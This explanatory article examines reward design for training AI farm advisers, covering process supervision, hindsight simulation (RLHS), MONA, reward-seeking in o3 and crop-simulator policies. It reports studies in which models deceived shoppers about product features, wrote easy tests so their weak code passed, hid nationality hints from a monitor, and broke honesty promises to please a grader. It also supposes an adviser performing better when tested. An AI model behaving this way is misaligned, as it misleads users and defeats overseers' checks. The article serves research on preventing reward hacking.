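Check strips can show that a tool's advice is wrong, but developers still have to train the tool to give better advice. For language models, they often use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A developer who releases a new version every three months would go through about four versions before seeing the harvest from this autumn's advice, and so may be tempted to reward a result that arrives sooner.

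### Four ways to score one recommendation

Suppose a model in training must recommend a nitrogen rate for the invented field, where the optimal rate is 177.5 kg/ha. The farmer is worried about running short and had planned to use 237.5 kg/ha. The table shows which rate each kind of reward could favor.

| Source of the reward | When it arrives | Rate that scores highest | Profit lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
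| The farmer's immediate rating | Seconds | 237.5 kg/ha, if the farmer likes to hear that the plan was right | $72/ha |
| Experts' approval of the reasoning | Days | 209 kg/ha, if the experts trust the 1.2 Rule | About $19/ha |
| Profit in a crop simulator | Minutes | 197.5 kg/ha, if the simulator assumes 20 kg/ha too little soil nitrogen | $8/ha |
| Profit from real harvests | Up to a year | 177.5 kg/ha, averaged over many comparable fields | 0 |

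The errors in the first three rows are invented, and a worse simulator could easily do more harm than the ratings. But each reward trains the model to give advice that scores well, even where the score is wrong. Only real profit has no such error, and it comes too late to train the version that gave the advice.

### Judging the reasoning instead of the harvest

Trainers can reward a model for its results, which is called outcome supervision, or for how it reached its answer, which is called process supervision. The main argument for process supervision is that trainers don't have to wait for results. People already rely on it for decisions they can't test in advance. For example, engineers approve a bridge design by checking the calculations before anyone builds it.

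An agronomist could check a nitrogen recommendation in the same way. The model would estimate how much nitrogen the soil will supply and how the crop will respond to more, then use prices to calculate the optimal rate. The agronomist could score each step within minutes. Process supervision should also make cheating harder, because a model rewarded only for a final score gets credit for any method that raises it, however strange.

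A developer who insists on approved steps may lose customers to one who trains the whole system on its final score, since that usually produces a better score. A more serious problem for farm advice is that experts can approve wrong reasoning. The 1.2 Rule looks sensible at every step, and experts accepted it for decades. A model trained on their approval would have learned to apply the rule consistently and explain it well. Adding more reviewers would not have helped if they had all learned the same rule.

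Reviewers can reduce this risk by asking for evidence from field trials at each step. By the mid-1990s, a reviewer who asked which trials supported the rule that bigger crops need more fertilizer would have discovered its weakness. The same question would have helped less in 1973, when there was much less evidence, because process supervision is limited by what experts know at the time.

### Showing raters simulated consequences

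Someone who rates advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out, and the AI can influence that guess. Training on such ratings can therefore teach the AI to raise false hopes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to fix this in *RLHS*. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result, and the rater sees this simulation before giving a score.

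Liang and colleagues tested the method on a shopping chatbot. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see which of three models had it. They measured how well the purchase served the customer on a scale they called true utility. Buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

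For training, a large language model played the customers and raters. In one comparison, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. A chatbot trained with hindsight received a lower rating, 0.41, but had a higher true utility, 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tried two chatbots, one trained each way, on 200 people.

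| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, so star ratings may mislead a developer who uses them to judge a farm chatbot.

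The method also worked with a weaker simulator. When the small model being trained simulated the outcomes itself, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator is still useful because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer.

That argument is convincing about honesty but less so about accuracy. The shopping simulator mainly had to reveal whether a television had a feature already listed in a table. A crop simulator has to predict a harvest, and its mistakes become part of the reward. In the example above, hindsight would remove the incentive to flatter the farmer but would train the model to recommend 197.5 kg/ha. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, complicated chains of events may need more than a simple simulation.

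On a farm, raters would also need to see the right outcome. The simulated harvest at 237.5 kg/ha looks excellent on its own, so developers should have raters compare simulated profit at several rates instead of judging one harvest.

### Rewarding one step at a time

An AI that gives advice over a whole season has more ways to cheat, because its early recommendations can affect how later ones are scored. Suppose an adviser first tells the farmer where to put the well-fertilized reference strip, then recommends nitrogen for the rest of the field, and is rewarded when the field looks as green as the strip. It could raise its score by choosing poor soil for the strip. An agronomist who looked only at the final comparison would judge the field healthy.

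*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to remove the incentive for such plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, credits it only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later. In the example, an agronomist would score the position of the strip before anyone measured its color. The adviser would get no credit for the later comparison, so training would not teach it to rig the strip.

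Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a language model that had to write tests for a computer program and then write the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very easy tests, which its poor programs then passed. With MONA it earned a lower reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided each case from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and a monitor failed to catch the hints. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

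MONA reduces performance because the AI can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a brilliant move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. They write that MONA will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary training, and they don't recommend it for current systems, because people can usually still detect and correct cheating by those systems.

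On a farm, that drawback could include repeating the experts' errors. With enough real harvests, an adviser trained in the ordinary way might discover that some very large maize crops need little fertilizer. Overseers who believe in the 1.2 Rule would give a MONA adviser lower marks for recommending so little. Under MONA, overseers must not base approval on the observed results of the AI's own actions, but they can learn from separate field trials and revise what they approve before the next round of training.

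The two research groups disagree about simulated outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each loan summary by letting a fixed copy of a model make the decision and checking the result. The hints about nationality reappeared because the fixed model responded to them too. The researchers concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its consequences, even simulated ones.

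The choice between hindsight and MONA depends on what the adviser does. A single nitrogen recommendation is one step, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. Hindsight addresses that problem directly. MONA is useful when an adviser makes a series of recommendations and can influence the measurements used to score it.

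### Models that side with their grader

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to work out what its grader will reward and aim for that, even when the model has learned that users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and an honest model behave alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

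Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model sided with its grader or its users by changing what it believed each preferred. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies wrote in the style they had been taught the grader preferred, the model was siding with the grader.

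They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
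| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but it doesn't show that any farm adviser behaves this way. The tests mainly involved coding, the strength of the trend varied between tasks, and Højmark and colleagues stress that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another. Safety training might also reduce the effect, though they doubt that standard methods would reliably remove it.

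Training an adviser on a proxy still carries a risk. Suppose developers reward a language model when the crop's canopy is green. A reward-seeking model could recommend 237.5 kg/ha because it expects the grader to check color, even if it could calculate that the farmer would lose $72. Adding soil nitrate to the reward would catch that error, but the model might then give advice that satisfies both measurements without helping the farmer. It might also give better advice when it thinks someone is testing it, so a good benchmark score would be weaker evidence of how it treats farmers.

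### Learning inside crop simulators

A simulator can run a season in seconds, so a program can learn from thousands of simulated harvests before giving any advice. *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection* (2026) describes a typical reward for maize in Florida, in dollars per hectare:

reward = 0.158 × yield − 0.79 × nitrogen − 1.10 × irrigation − w × nitrate lost

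Yield, nitrogen and nitrate are in kilograms per hectare, and irrigation is in millimeters. The weight w is a penalty for pollution. On the invented field without irrigation, this reward is highest at 180 kg/ha of nitrogen if w is zero. If a fifth of each extra kilogram of nitrogen washes away and w is $2, it is highest at about 170 kg/ha. The developer's choice of w therefore changes the advice before any learning begins.

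Leaving a cost out of a reward function can have absurd results. A table in *CROPS* (2024) includes a program that applied 19,920 kg/ha of nitrogen to simulated maize, 55 times the standard rate in that comparison. It scored 1,598 on one reward function and about −14,000 on another. These scores are consistent with the first function charging for water but not for nitrogen. Trial and error was enough for the program to exploit this, without any concept of a grader.

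A farmer would recognize 19,920 kg/ha as absurd, but smaller errors in the simulator are harder to notice. *AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained language models in three crop simulators. Models that reasoned before answering did better than conventional neural networks in droughts and other weather they hadn't trained on. But in four of six pairings, training in one simulator lowered the score in another. For example, an untrained model scored 2.33 in the WOFOST simulator, where 0 meant applying nothing and 1 meant following simple agronomic rules. Training in one of the other simulators reduced this to 2.13, and training in the other reduced it to 1.94.

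The two exceptions are not very encouraging, since the untrained model scored zero in those cases only because it failed to answer in the required format. The simulators differed in units, available actions and locations as well as in how crops grew, so the study can't show which difference hurt performance. Still, a real farm also differs from any simulator in many ways at once.

Programs may also learn to rely on information that farmers don't have. When Gui and colleagues hid the measurements of soil water and nutrients, the trained model's score fell from roughly 5 to 0.94. *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2022) describes one solution, which is to train a second program to copy the first using only what a farm can measure. The researchers planned field experiments to test it.

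### What happened in real fields

Few learned policies have been used on farms, and the published tests provide little evidence about harvests. In *Interoperable agricultural digital twins with reinforcement learning intelligence*, Kallenberg, Baja and colleagues describe one of the tests closest to the maize farmer's problem. In 2025 they used a program trained in WOFOST to advise on 90 hectares of winter wheat in Lithuania. The program got its information from a simulated copy of each part of the field, updated with measurements of the real crop.

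The program recommended 40 kg/ha of nitrogen in early March and 70 in early April. Local agronomists recommended 30 and 80, the same total. Kallenberg and colleagues estimated that the two schedules would have similar effects on the crop, but reported no measured yields. It is reassuring that the program recommended nothing extreme, but its agreement with the agronomists can't show that either recommendation was right, because both totals could be too high.

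Irrigation gives faster feedback. In *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (2023), a learned policy ran for 15 days on almond trees and used 9.52% less water than a standard method, with no visible harm to the trees. *Integrated strategies for enhanced drought tolerance in tomato* cites a 56-day test in which another policy used 55% less water than manual irrigation. Neither result includes a harvest, and mild water stress can reduce a crop without obviously damaging the plants.

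The most impressive result comes from *IGrow* (2021), which reports that automated control of real tomato greenhouses raised yields by 10.15% and net profit by 92.70% compared with expert growers. The system used real harvest data to correct its simulator as it ran, which is a good example for other tools. But it chose its actions with a search method that its developers call heuristic, so the result isn't clear evidence for reinforcement learning. Greenhouses also keep out much of the weather that makes field advice hard to judge.

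There is even less evidence for chatbots. According to the review *YOLO-Based Vision Perception and Automation for Agricultural Robots*, nobody had yet demonstrated reinforcement learning combined with large models for farm decisions under real field conditions.

### Training on old harvests

Real harvests can still train a model that didn't exist when the crop was growing. The simplest way would be to save each recommendation with the profit that followed, then reward later models with that profit when they give similar advice, but this would bring back confounding. In the earlier example of a region with three soils, farmers who applied 200 kg/ha of nitrogen on good soil earned $1,740 per hectare after paying for it, while those who applied 140 kg/ha on poor soil earned $1,082. A model rewarded with raw profit could learn to recommend 200 kg/ha everywhere, although 177.5 kg/ha was best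 on every soil.

Trials with several nitrogen rates are much more useful, because developers can use the resulting yield response curves to both train and judge later models. Suppose a trial in 2025 found an optimal rate of 150 kg/ha, and a new model in 2028, given only the information the farmer had in 2025, recommends 170 kg/ha. The developer can calculate from the curve in less than a second that this rate would have earned the farmer $8 per hectare less than the optimal rate, and base the reward on that difference.

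A model trained on only a few seasons may fit its advice to the weather of those years. A model that had simply learned the average optimal rate from the 2023 and 2024 Iowa trials would have recommended about 45 kg/ha too much in 2025. Developers should therefore also use long-term experiments and test each model on whole seasons left out of its training.

Until there are enough seasons of results, a developer could combine several sources of reward, using each for what it is suited to assess. Farmers' ratings can show whether an answer was clear, and specialists can reject a dangerous herbicide or a nitrogen calculation with no trial evidence. Simulators can help find promising rates, but trials should determine how much reward a rate gets. The developer should also keep a random set of check strips permanently out of training, for testing only.
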